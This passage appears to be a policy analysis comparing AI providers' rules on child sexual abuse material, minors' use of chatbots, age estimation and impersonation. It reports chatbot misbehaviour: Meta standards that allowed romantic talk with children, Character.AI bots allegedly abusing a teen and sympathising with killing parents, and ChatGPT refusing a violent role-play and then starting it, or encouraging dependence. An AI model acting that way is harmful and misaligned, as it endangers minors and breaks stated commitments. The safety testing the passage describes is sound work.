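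The June 2024 version replaced the paragraph with six items. It added bans on trafficking, sextortion, impersonating a minor, instructions for concealing abuse, and role-play that promotes paedophilic relationships. Users could not "facilitate or depict child abuse of any form", which would have stopped a novelist from writing a scene where a father hits his son.

Anthropic later removed "or depict" from that item. It also expanded "fetishize minors" to include sexualising them, extended the item to fiction and role-play, and defined a minor as anyone under 18. These changes made the clause stricter about sexualised fiction but more lenient towards serious writing about abuse. ConductAtlas recorded the revised wording before the latest revision, which took effect in November 2026.

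The latest revision mostly expanded what Anthropic reports to the authorities. The company had already promised to report CSAM and anyone coercing or enticing a minor into sexual activity. It now also reports activity that helps people produce or distribute CSAM, and situations in which a minor "may be at imminent risk" of sexual abuse or exploitation.

### The law behind the clauses

Countries agree about photographs of real children being abused. They differ on pictures and text that involve no real child.

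| Material | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child | Illegal if sexually explicit | Illegal if indecent | Illegal if sexually explicit or made for a sexual purpose |
| Realistic generated image | Illegal, with a possible defence if no real child was involved | Illegal if indecent | Illegal on the same terms as a photograph |
| Drawing or cartoon | Illegal if obscene | Illegal if pornographic and grossly offensive, among other conditions | Illegal on the same terms as a photograph |
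| Written story | No specific offence, but obscenity law applies | No specific offence, but obscenity law applies to publication | Can be illegal if it mainly describes such acts for a sexual purpose |

The American position comes from a dispute about harm. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban child pornography that wasn't legally obscene, largely because making it abuses children. In 1996, Congress also banned sexual pictures that only appear to show a minor. The Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), with the majority reasoning that a wholly virtual image records no crime and that making it creates no victim. The government had argued that such images encourage abusers and make it harder to prosecute cases involving images of real children, but the Court found the link to actual abuse too indirect. It left in place a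 separate ban on altered pictures of identifiable children.

Congress responded in 2003 with two narrower rules. One covers computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer couldn't tell apart from images of a real minor. A defendant can escape conviction for possessing or distributing such an image by proving that no actual minor was used to produce it, unless it shows an identifiable child. This defence may be weaker for AI images than for older computer graphics, since a model may have been trained on photographs of real children. The other rule covers obscene drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the child depicted exists.

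The rule on obscene images has its own constitutional limit, because the Supreme Court has protected the possession of obscene material at home since 1969. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on that precedent to dismiss a charge against a man for possessing AI-generated images. He still faced charges of producing and distributing them, and the government appealed the dismissal.

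The test in British law is whether a photograph is indecent, which is a lower bar than sexually explicit. Since 1994 the same test has applied to "pseudo-photographs", which are computer-made images that look like photographs. A 2009 law added drawings and other images that don't look like photographs, including those of imaginary children. Canada's definition is the broadest of the three. It covers anyone "depicted as" under 18 and includes writing and audio, but there is a defence for work that has a legitimate purpose in art, education, science or medicine and poses no undue risk to children.

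A chatbot provider with users in all three countries could apply a different rule in each, but it would gain little. Anthropic's clause, with its fixed age line and its mention of fiction, is closer to Canadian law than to US law, so Americans can't use Claude for some writing they could lawfully do without it. Few legitimate writers will lose much, as long as the provider distinguishes sexualising a child from writing about abuse.

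### Four lawful requests

A survivor might ask a chatbot to edit a chapter of her memoir about abuse she suffered at nine. If the chapter explains what happened and which adults ignored it, without sexual detail, it complies with the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXSI and Meta because it neither sexualises nor exploits a child. Google's ban covers the chapter because of the words "relates to", so she would need the company's exception for documentary or artistic work. Google can make that exception because the chapter is lawful. Anthropic's promise to report cases where children are at imminent risk shouldn't apply to abuse that ended decades ago, unless she mentions that the abuser now has access to other children.

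A school might ask a chatbot for a lesson that teaches staff to recognise the warning signs of grooming and respond when a pupil discloses abuse. No company intends to forbid this, and Google's exception includes educational work. It is less clear whether the rules allow an interactive exercise in which the chatbot plays a pupil who confides in a teacher, because the chatbot would be impersonating a minor, which Anthropic names in its rule on grooming. The exercise should be acceptable, since the teachers know that the pupil is invented and nobody is being groomed. But a filter that detects only a child's voice discussing abuse, without that context, may still block it.

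In a crime novel, a detective discovers that a respected coach abused children 30 years earlier. The abuse is mentioned as a fact but never depicted, and the story follows its effect on the town. It was doubtful whether Anthropic's 2023 wording allowed even a brief description. Today only Google's wording could be a problem for the novel, and its artistic exception allows it.

The last writer has a character called only "the student", who could be 12 or 30. In most scenes the character's age is irrelevant, so a chatbot has no reason to ask. It is decisive if the writer wants sexual content, and none of the five clauses covers what to do when the age is missing. Anthropic rarely has to resolve this because it also bans explicit content about adults. SpaceXSI has no such ban, so Grok has to decide from any clues in the story.

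British law on drawn images has a workable test, which is whether the overall impression is of a child. A provider applying it would look at schooling, guardians and physical description, and leave out sexual content if the evidence was mixed. Some writers would then have to state that a character is an adult. But a stated age isn't enough by itself, since anyone can type "18" above a description of a child.

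### The duty to report

American law requires online providers to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police through its CyberTipline. Providers must report the material once they learn of it, but they don't have to search for it. Since 2024 they have also had to report child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, and to preserve the contents of each report for a year. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that.

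Some companies promise to report more than the law requires. OpenAI reports requests as well as uploads, so it may report a user even if the model produced nothing. The reporting statute doesn't mention the 2003 offence on obscene drawings, but SpaceXSI's promise to report "suspected child sexual abuse material" has no exception for drawings.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to register with NCMEC or a local hotline before they need it, and to attach a stable identifier to each user's requests so that one abuser doesn't disrupt service for everyone else. OpenAI tells developers when it detects their users trying to generate or upload CSAM, and bans developers who don't deal with a persistent pattern.

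Reports to NCMEC have risen quickly. OpenAI sent 947 in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Across all companies, NCMEC counted about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Amazon sent the vast majority of the 2025 reports after finding suspected material in data it had collected for training AI.

These figures are not a count of AI-generated images. Amazon's reports concerned material that existed before any model was trained on it. OpenAI's include old photographs that users uploaded, sometimes asking ChatGPT to describe them. One report can contain many files, and several reports can concern the same person. The 79-fold rise in OpenAI's reports also reflects more users, new ways to upload pictures and better detection.

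A low number is just as hard to interpret, because a provider with few reports may have little abuse on its service or may not be looking for it. ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety software, notes in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that a few companies send the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers send too few or none. It warns that hotline figures measure detection and reporting, not the amount of abuse, and may rise simply because more companies get good tools.

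### Why testing is legally risky

Providers normally find weaknesses in a model by trying to make it produce prohibited content. Testing for child sexual abuse material this way can be a crime, because if the safeguards fail, the tester has created illegal material.

OpenAI says American law forbids this kind of testing even with simulated CSAM. That may overstate the law, since there is a defence for images made without any real child. But the defence only helps after someone has been charged, and it doesn't cover obscenity charges or pictures of an identifiable child, so a company's lawyers would have good reason to forbid the test. Runway, which makes video-generation models, describes the same limit in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, committing to thorough testing "to the extent legally permissible".

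Companies can reduce the risk by removing CSAM from training data, as OpenAI and Runway say they do. This doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, because it can combine things it learned separately. Without direct tests, a provider has to rely on indirect evidence that its safeguards work.

To address this, the British government added an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill in November 2025. It allows ministers to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce CSAM. Without permission, these organisations could only respond after someone had made the images and put them online. The same bill creates an offence of possessing or supplying AI tools designed to generate CSAM.

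OpenAI wants similar protection in the United States and has supported a New York bill that would shield responsible efforts to detect and report AI-generated CSAM. Its April 2026 policy blueprint also calls for updated laws on AI-generated and altered material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026). Such protection would reduce the company's legal risk, but it would also benefit the public if the company could find failures before users did. An exemption needs tight limits because anyone caught with such images could otherwise claim to be a tester. The British approach of authorising testers in advance deals with this better than a defence raised afterwards.

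### What OpenAI released in November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier that estimates whether a picture contains CSAM. The older technique, hash matching, compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images investigators have already identified. It can't detect new images, which is a serious gap now that people can generate them in seconds. OpenAI's classifier examines the picture itself and separately flags pictures that may be AI-generated. NCMEC helped train and evaluate it, using restricted data from past cases.

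Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer pictures than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. A picture flagged by the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to contain abuse. With fewer false alarms, the people who review flagged pictures could spend more time on real cases.

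Three companies tested the classifier before its release. Reviewers at fal, which hosts AI image and video models, confirmed that 72 percent of the high-confidence flags were previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These figures aren't comparable, because only SafetyKit's measures what share of cases the classifier detects, while the other two cover only cases it had already flagged.

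OpenAI also published a model card with the classifier's error rates, the first for any CSAM classifier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught about 61.3 percent of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for other racial groups. If the test images resemble those in circulation, the tool protects Black children considerably less than others. ROOST also reports that the tool performs worse for the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video.

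Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect it to find the cause. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, which connected its software to the classifier for the launch, so their praise isn't fully independent. Their point about comparison still holds, because other developers publish no such figures and nobody outside those companies can tell whether their classifiers are better or worse.

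The classifier is free for organisations that OpenAI approves. They must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, and ROOST's free software, Coop, lets them do both. Small companies could rarely afford this kind of detection before.

The release also changed how OpenAI responds when someone tries to use ChatGPT to find abusive material. ChatGPT interrupts with a warning about the consequences and directs the user to specialist help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

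This seems milder than OpenAI's 2025 statement, which promised an immediate ban and a report for anyone who requested or uploaded CSAM. The warnings may be for people who search for material without uploading or trying to generate any, but Newsroom America's summary doesn't specify which actions lead to a warning and which to a ban. One argument for warning people after a first search is that it gives them a chance to get help, while a ban removes them from ChatGPT but doesn't stop them from looking elsewhere. OpenAI developed its warnings with input from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, and from two academics who had evaluated a trial of deterrent messages.

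OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, on how chatbots should respond when users disclose abuse. A 12-year-old who tells a chatbot what an uncle did may use the same words that a filter flags in an abuser's request. Blocking the conversation would then cut off a child asking for help.

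## What a chatbot may say to a minor

The ban on sexualising children applies to users of all ages, but other rules apply only when the user is a minor. A provider may refuse a 15-year-old a gory horror scene, a strict diet plan or a flirtatious role-play that it would give an adult, even if no child appears in it.

These rules affect many minors. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) cites a survey which found that 67 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots, and 40 percent named ChatGPT. The youngest were under 13, the minimum age most providers set.

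### Minimum ages and teen rules

A provider can exclude minors, admit them under stricter rules, or let operators serve them and make those operators responsible for their safety. Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to have a Claude account, but it lets operators build products for children on Claude. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all admit teenagers.

| Provider | Minimum age | Conditions for under-18s |
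|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18 | No Claude account, but operators may serve minors with extra safeguards |
| OpenAI | 13 | A parent's permission, and the restrictions in ChatGPT for Teens |
| Google | 13, or younger with an account that a parent manages | Stricter content filters |
| Meta | 13 | No romantic conversations, and no AI characters since early 2026 |
| xAI | 13 | A parent's permission |
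| Character.AI | 13, or 16 in the EU | No open-ended chat |

The entries for Google, xAI and Character.AI describe their rules in 2025, which the companies may have changed since.

Under Anthropic's guidance, a company that builds a maths tutor for 12-year-olds on Claude must check ages, filter content, monitor for problems and explain safe use to its customers. It must also obey children's privacy laws, such as the American one that requires a parent's consent before a service collects data from a child under 13. This arrangement works well when the operator knows its users, as a school does, but a small start-up may know no more about them than Anthropic would, and have fewer staff to deal with problems.

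On Anthropic's own app, a classifier flags conversations in which users say they are under 18, and the company closes accounts it confirms belong to minors.

Age limits and parental permission requirements do little if nobody checks them. The Institute found that OpenAI requires a parent's permission but doesn't verify it at sign-up. Common Sense Media (2026), the American non-profit that runs the Institute, rated Grok unsafe for teenagers in January, partly because Grok was poor at identifying users under 18. The non-profit also found that Grok often generated sexual and violent material.

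### Meta's leaked rules on children

Meta's published rules gave parents little idea of what its chatbots could say to a child. A much more detailed document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, set out in more than 200 pages which answers staff and contractors should accept when training Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. This rulebook, which Reuters reported on in August 2025, was the same one that allowed some demeaning statements about race. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it, according to the Reuters report carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

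Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could comment on a child's attractiveness, and one example of an acceptable answer admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. It could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. As worded, that limit didn't cover users aged 13 to 17, who are old enough to have their own accounts. According to the document, acceptable answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the examples show what Meta would tolerate, not how its chatbots usually spoke to children.

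After Reuters sent questions, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or role-play romantically with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said banned content that sexualises children. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. The company left unchanged some other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to release the revised document.

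These rules had worked examples and their own age limit, so someone had evidently thought about them, and they were probably not just a mistake. Senior staff may have approved the document without reading every example. That would make the approval careless, but it wouldn't explain who wrote the rules or why.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the report. Later that month, 44 attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would hold them responsible for harm to children. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, ordered seven companies to explain how they limit the risks of companion chatbots to young people. The seven included Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Character.AI and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

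At the end of August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. In October it announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version, but that teenagers could still use the main assistant.

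The later changes mostly concern parents. *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July Meta introduced alerts for parents whose children talk to its AI about suicide or self-harm. *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that in October the company brought supervision tools to the Meta AI app worldwide. In August, Meta reached an agreement on teenagers with 51 attorneys general. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta calls on TikTok and YouTube to join it, which suggests that the agreement is mainly about social networks.

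A chatbot that refuses to discuss self-harm may hurt the teenagers the refusal is supposed to protect. Common Sense Media criticised Meta AI for engaging with harmful behaviour while rejecting teenagers who sought help. A chatbot can refuse to describe methods of self-harm and still listen, give a hotline number and encourage the user to tell an adult.

### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for teenagers

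Meta could suspend its AI characters and still offer teenagers an assistant. This was harder for Character.AI, because talking to characters was its main product.

In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company for the wrongful death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to the radio station KPUG, she alleges that a chatbot drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide. Two Texas families sued that December. One alleged that when a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. More families sued in September 2025, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had died by suicide.

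In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle several of these cases, including Garcia's, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to those deaths.

Character.AI introduced a separate model with stricter rules for teenagers in late 2024, and later added reports for parents. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. In the meantime, it limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce that limit. They could still use the characters to make videos and stories.

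Ending the chats addresses emotional dependence, which a filter for sexual content can't prevent. A story with a fixed cast and an ending is less likely to cause dependence. But as with Replika, withdrawing the chats may have hurt users who were already attached, even with a month's notice.

### How a provider estimates a user's age

Whether a provider excludes teenagers or gives them a restricted version, it has to know which users they are. Asking for a date of birth is simple, but a child can easily lie. Some providers therefore use age estimation, which infers from a person's behaviour or face whether they are under 18, without checking a document. OpenAI started introducing it in ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describe these steps:

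1. The user gives an age at sign-up. Anyone who enters an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into the teen version.
2. A model examines other signals, such as how old the account is, what time of day the person uses it and which general topics they discuss.
3. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT applies the teen restrictions. It also notifies users it has moved from the adult version. Estimates can change, so this may happen to an adult who has used the account normally for months.
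4. An adult can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside company, by taking a live selfie or uploading an identity document. The options depend on the country, and in Italy Persona may ask for both.
5. Persona sends OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the image, which it deletes within seven days. Once it has confirmed that the user is an adult, ChatGPT lifts the restrictions and stops estimating their age.

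OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age.

The system's error rate, which Axios reported as more than 10 percent, was one of the concerns behind OpenAI's decision to shelve its adult mode. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classified about 12 percent of minors as adults, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million would get the adult version. The real number may be lower, because teenagers who give their true age don't depend on the estimate. OpenAI said the system performed in line with industry standards, according to Business Today (2026).

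ChatGPT's age detection also mistakes some adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users stuck in the teen version who felt that proving their age would invade their privacy.

A provider can mistake fewer minors for adults if it accepts mistaking more adults for minors, and vice versa. For example, a hypothetical chatbot has 10 million users, 1 million of them under 18. A model gives each account a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for users who seem younger. Every account at or above a threshold gets the teen version.

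| Threshold | Teenagers treated as adults | Adults treated as teenagers | Adults' share of the teen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 300,000 (30%) | 90,000 (1%) | 11% |
| 50 | 120,000 (12%) | 450,000 (5%) | 34% |
| 20 | 30,000 (3%) | 1,800,000 (20%) | 65% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 puts another 180,000 teenagers in the teen version but restricts 360,000 more adults, or two for each teenager. Lowering it from 50 to 20 protects only 90,000 more teenagers and restricts another 1.35 million adults, or 15 for each teenager. At a threshold of 20, most people in the teen version are adults.

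The best threshold depends on what the teen version blocks and how easily adults can leave it. Mistaking fifteen adults for minors may be acceptable if each only loses access to some gory fiction until they take a selfie. It is harder to justify if many of them would rather not send a stranger a photo of their face. Reducing both the number of adults treated as minors and the number of minors treated as adults requires a more accurate model.

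### What ChatGPT for Teens promised

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and settings that it applies to accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The Model Spec's section on users under 18 also rules out first-person sexual or violent role-play, "even if it is non-graphic and non-explicit".

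Parents who link their account to their child's can block ChatGPT at certain hours, but they can't read the conversations. OpenAI alerts them if it detects signs of serious danger, such as suicide, self-harm or violence, and it added eating disorders to the list in September. For homework, the teen version encourages using Study mode, which asks guiding questions instead of giving the answer.

### How it performed in a test

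The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in the five weeks before the launch and again from 25 August to 28 September, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service. The testers ran these prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

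| Share of answers to the 201 crisis prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Suggested a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT more often told teenagers to talk to an adult, but less often named a hotline. The share of answers naming one fell most for depression, from 63 to 3 percent. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88 to 77 percent. Reviewers considered much of the advice clinically sound, and ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm or extreme dieting.

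The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen version may not have caused the decline. Even without the comparison, ChatGPT gave no crisis resource in more than a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists wanted one. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that its larger data show an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18. Both findings could be true, since the Institute repeated the same prompts, whereas OpenAI's total could rise because more teenagers were talking about a crisis.

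The limits on role-play worked better for sex than for violence. ChatGPT refused every explicitly romantic or sexual role-play the testers requested. When they asked it to act out a scene with an armed woman threatening to harm herself, it declined and then began the scene in the next sentence. ChatGPT also still spoke like a friend. When a tester wrote that their other friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same words it had used before the launch.

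The homework features were easy to avoid. ChatGPT often reminded teenagers about Study mode but completed all 80 assignments when they ignored the reminder. During study hours set by a parent, a teenager could leave Study mode by deleting a short tag from the message. OpenAI told Axios that this was deliberate and that it designed study hours as a flexible default after consulting teenagers and education experts.

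### Did the alerts and the age estimates fail?

OpenAI's strongest objections concern the parental alerts and the age estimates. To test the alerts, the Institute created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and discussed suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for up to an hour. These tests triggered no alerts, while its longer tests triggered four over several weeks. The two alerts before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on the subject.

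The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that a link between two accounts takes several hours to become active, and that much of the testing happened before then. This delay could explain the same pattern, because the accounts that triggered alerts had been linked for weeks. But NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) quotes the Institute's head, Tom Siegel, as saying that several of the accounts that triggered no alerts had been linked long enough. If he is right, the delay can't explain every failure. The Institute hasn't published how many accounts were in each group, so its theory about account history remains a guess.

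OpenAI hadn't told parents clearly enough about the delay. It updated its help page to mention the three-hour wait only after seeing the Institute's draft. A parent who linked the accounts during a family crisis could have relied on an alert that wasn't yet active.

To test age estimation, the Institute registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 messages over seven days on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. In some messages, the user explicitly claimed to be 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers but never switched to the teen version.

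OpenAI told Axios that it deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks to make an estimate, so the test ended too soon to show whether the accounts would eventually have switched. OpenAI also said it applies some weaker protections in the meantime, but the testers saw no sign of them. Two weeks is still a long time for a child to wait for full protection after telling the chatbot that she is 13. OpenAI may not want to restrict an adult's account because of a joke or a line of fiction, but it could restrict the conversation straight away and decide about the account later.

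The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents wouldn't realise how little the new version differs from the old one.

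This is good evidence that parents shouldn't rely on the alerts, but weaker evidence for excluding teenagers, because the test didn't examine what they would do instead. Some would register as adults, and the Institute's results suggest that OpenAI might not notice for at least a week. Others would turn to competitors with similar problems. Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford researchers tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and all four consistently failed to recognise mental-health conditions common among young people.

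### Contraception, a romance and an unknown age

A 16-year-old might ask a chatbot which contraceptives are most reliable and whether she can get them without telling her parents. OpenAI's teen rules restrict sexual role-play and graphic content but not health information, so ChatGPT should answer and point out that the law on consent to treatment depends on where she lives. Her question is also not among the dangers that trigger parental alerts. xAI requires her to have a parent's permission to use Grok, which she may not want to ask for if she can't discuss contraception at home. She can't open a Claude account, though a clinic could offer her a service built on Claude.

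If a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT for help with the first kiss in a romance about two classmates, an innocent scene in the third person should be acceptable. A sex scene between the classmates would break the ban on sexualising minors, and ChatGPT would refuse to write it for an adult novelist too. If the teenager makes both characters 30, that ban no longer applies, but the teen version of ChatGPT should still leave out explicit detail.

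He then asks ChatGPT to play the girlfriend so that he can practise the dialogue. OpenAI restricts even mild romantic role-play for teenagers, because the chatbot would be expressing affection to him rather than to another character. He loses a useful exercise, but he can still ask for a script with both parts. ChatGPT may not apply the rule consistently. The Institute found that ChatGPT rejected the line "I want to kiss you" but answered "Are you cheating on me?" as if it were the user's partner.

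A user registered as 19 mentions a chemistry test on Friday and asks for a sexual scene. The user could be a university student, a teacher or a 15-year-old who lied at sign-up. OpenAI's stated preference for the safer version makes sense here, because an adult mistaken for a minor loses only the scene, and only until they prove their age. If the same person asks about contraception, their age hardly matters, because teenagers and adults need mostly the same facts. A provider that gives both groups the same health information therefore does less harm when it gets someone's age wrong.

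### Protection, information and privacy

The case for special protection is strongest for the youngest users. Earlier research by Common Sense, cited by KPUG, found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice. Yet the Institute found no difference between how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. A single teen version is likely to be too permissive for the younger group or too restrictive for the older one. Separate versions would suit them better, but telling a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old is probably even harder than telling a minor from an adult.

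Stricter age checks would protect more children, but they would also collect more information about everyone. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI as calling identity checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff". Estimating age from behaviour avoids asking for ID, but it requires analysing what people talk about and when. Teenagers get little privacy in return. The Institute found that OpenAI trains its models on their conversations by default, as it does with adults'. Changing that default would improve their privacy without weakening any safeguard.

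Parental alerts carry a different risk, because the parent may be the source of the danger. One of the Institute's invented teenagers was a suicidal 14-year-old whose mother had died and who lived with an abusive father. The Institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but an alert would presumably have gone to the father. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* says the company may instead involve the police when a young user is in acute distress. For less urgent cases, OpenAI could let teenagers choose another adult to receive the alert, such as an aunt or a school counsellor.

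## Impersonation of real people

Providers' rules on impersonation and likeness cover four kinds of conduct. The first is deceiving people about who is speaking, as when a fraudster writes to a singer's fans in her name. The second is using a person's likeness without consent, as when a perfume company puts the singer's AI-generated face in an advert, even if the picture is labelled as artificial in the small print. The third is having a chatbot play a real person, usually without fooling anyone, as when a fan asks it to answer questions as the singer. The fourth is a chatbot making false claims about itself, such as telling the fan that it is human or a licensed therapist, which it can do without imitating anyone in particular.

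A rule written for one of these cases can easily miss another. A ban on using the singer's picture might not cover the fraudster, who doesn't need one, and a ban on deception might not cover the perfume company, which may not mislead anyone.

### What each clause requires

| Provider | What the clause prohibits | Does consent matter? | Does disclosure matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Impersonating someone "living or dead" in order to deceive | Not mentioned | Yes |
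| SpaceXSI (xAI) | "Deceptively impersonating a real person" | Not mentioned | Probably |
| OpenAI, likeness | Using a likeness "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI, impersonation | "Impersonation", with no definition | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | Impersonating people to misattribute content, mislead audiences or pass a bot off as human | Not mentioned | Yes, for parody, satire and fiction |

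Google's clause is the narrowest because it prohibits impersonation only when the user both fails to disclose it and intends to deceive. It is also the only one of these clauses that mentions the dead, so it clearly covers someone who generates a "lost letter" by a late novelist and sells it as genuine.

xAI lists deceptive impersonation among violations of privacy and the right of publicity, which is a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. The heading suggests a rule for the benefit of the person imitated, but the word "deceptively" makes it depend on whether the audience is fooled. Other items on xAI's list cover forged signatures and endorsements, and taking unauthorised actions on someone else's behalf.

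OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) prohibits using ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online, to impersonate people or organisations "without consent or legal right". A daughter with power of attorney for her father could therefore have the agent fill in a form in his name.

OpenAI's service terms are stricter about images and video than its usage policy. They prohibit users from using an uploaded image or video to reproduce a person's likeness without express consent, even if the result couldn't confuse anyone. They also require "all necessary rights". Turning a friend's holiday photo into an obvious cartoon without the friend's consent complies with the usage policy but breaks the service terms.

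Whether Anthropic's impersonation clause applies depends on the purpose of the imitation, but the company has a stricter rule for politics. Users may not create content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official or news outlet, including synthetic media without a disclosure, whether or not they intend to deceive.

### Characters that users build

Character.AI and Meta let people build and share chatbots with a name, a picture and a personality. Once a chatbot based on a real person is public, it can talk to strangers as that person without its maker doing anything further.

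When Meta launched its character builder, AI Studio, in 2024, users could create AI versions only of themselves, according to Tech.co's *Meta Launches Tool to Create Digital AI Doppelgängers*. By early 2025, the rules also allowed historical figures who had been dead for more than 100 years, Futurism reported. According to ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots Depicting Hitler*, the ban on living people applied to those who hadn't consented. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024) explains that characters must go through a review queue before they are shared with close friends or the public. Characters visible only to their maker are exempt.

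Character.AI also prohibits impersonation, and ConductAtlas notes that the company may remove characters based on celebrities or other public figures. The rule refers to "permissible contexts" but doesn't make clear what they are. Imitations of famous people are a familiar part of the service, and eSafety's *Character.AI*, a description for parents and teachers by Australia's online safety regulator, mentions them.

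Two smaller services set different limits. Cantina's *Community Guidelines and Policies* require a real person's express consent but make some allowance for parody of public figures. JanitorAI permits widely recognised celebrities but bars private individuals, influencers, streamers and sex workers, presumably because people such as streamers can attract obsessive fans, as film stars do, but lack the same legal and personal protection.

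### From a mock speech to a cloned voice

A comedian can request a speech in which the president replaces the cabinet with golden retrievers, and perform it as comedy, without breaking any of the four providers' rules. But a sober announcement of a troop withdrawal, formatted like an official transcript and posted without a label, breaks Anthropic's political rule because it falsely appears to come from an official. Google and xAI would consider whether the user meant to deceive. OpenAI's likeness rule is mainly about faces and voices, so for plain text the company would have to rely on its bans on deceit and impersonation. If the comedian wants a realistic video of the president, she may need his consent under OpenAI's likeness rule, unless the joke is so obvious that nobody could think the video is real.

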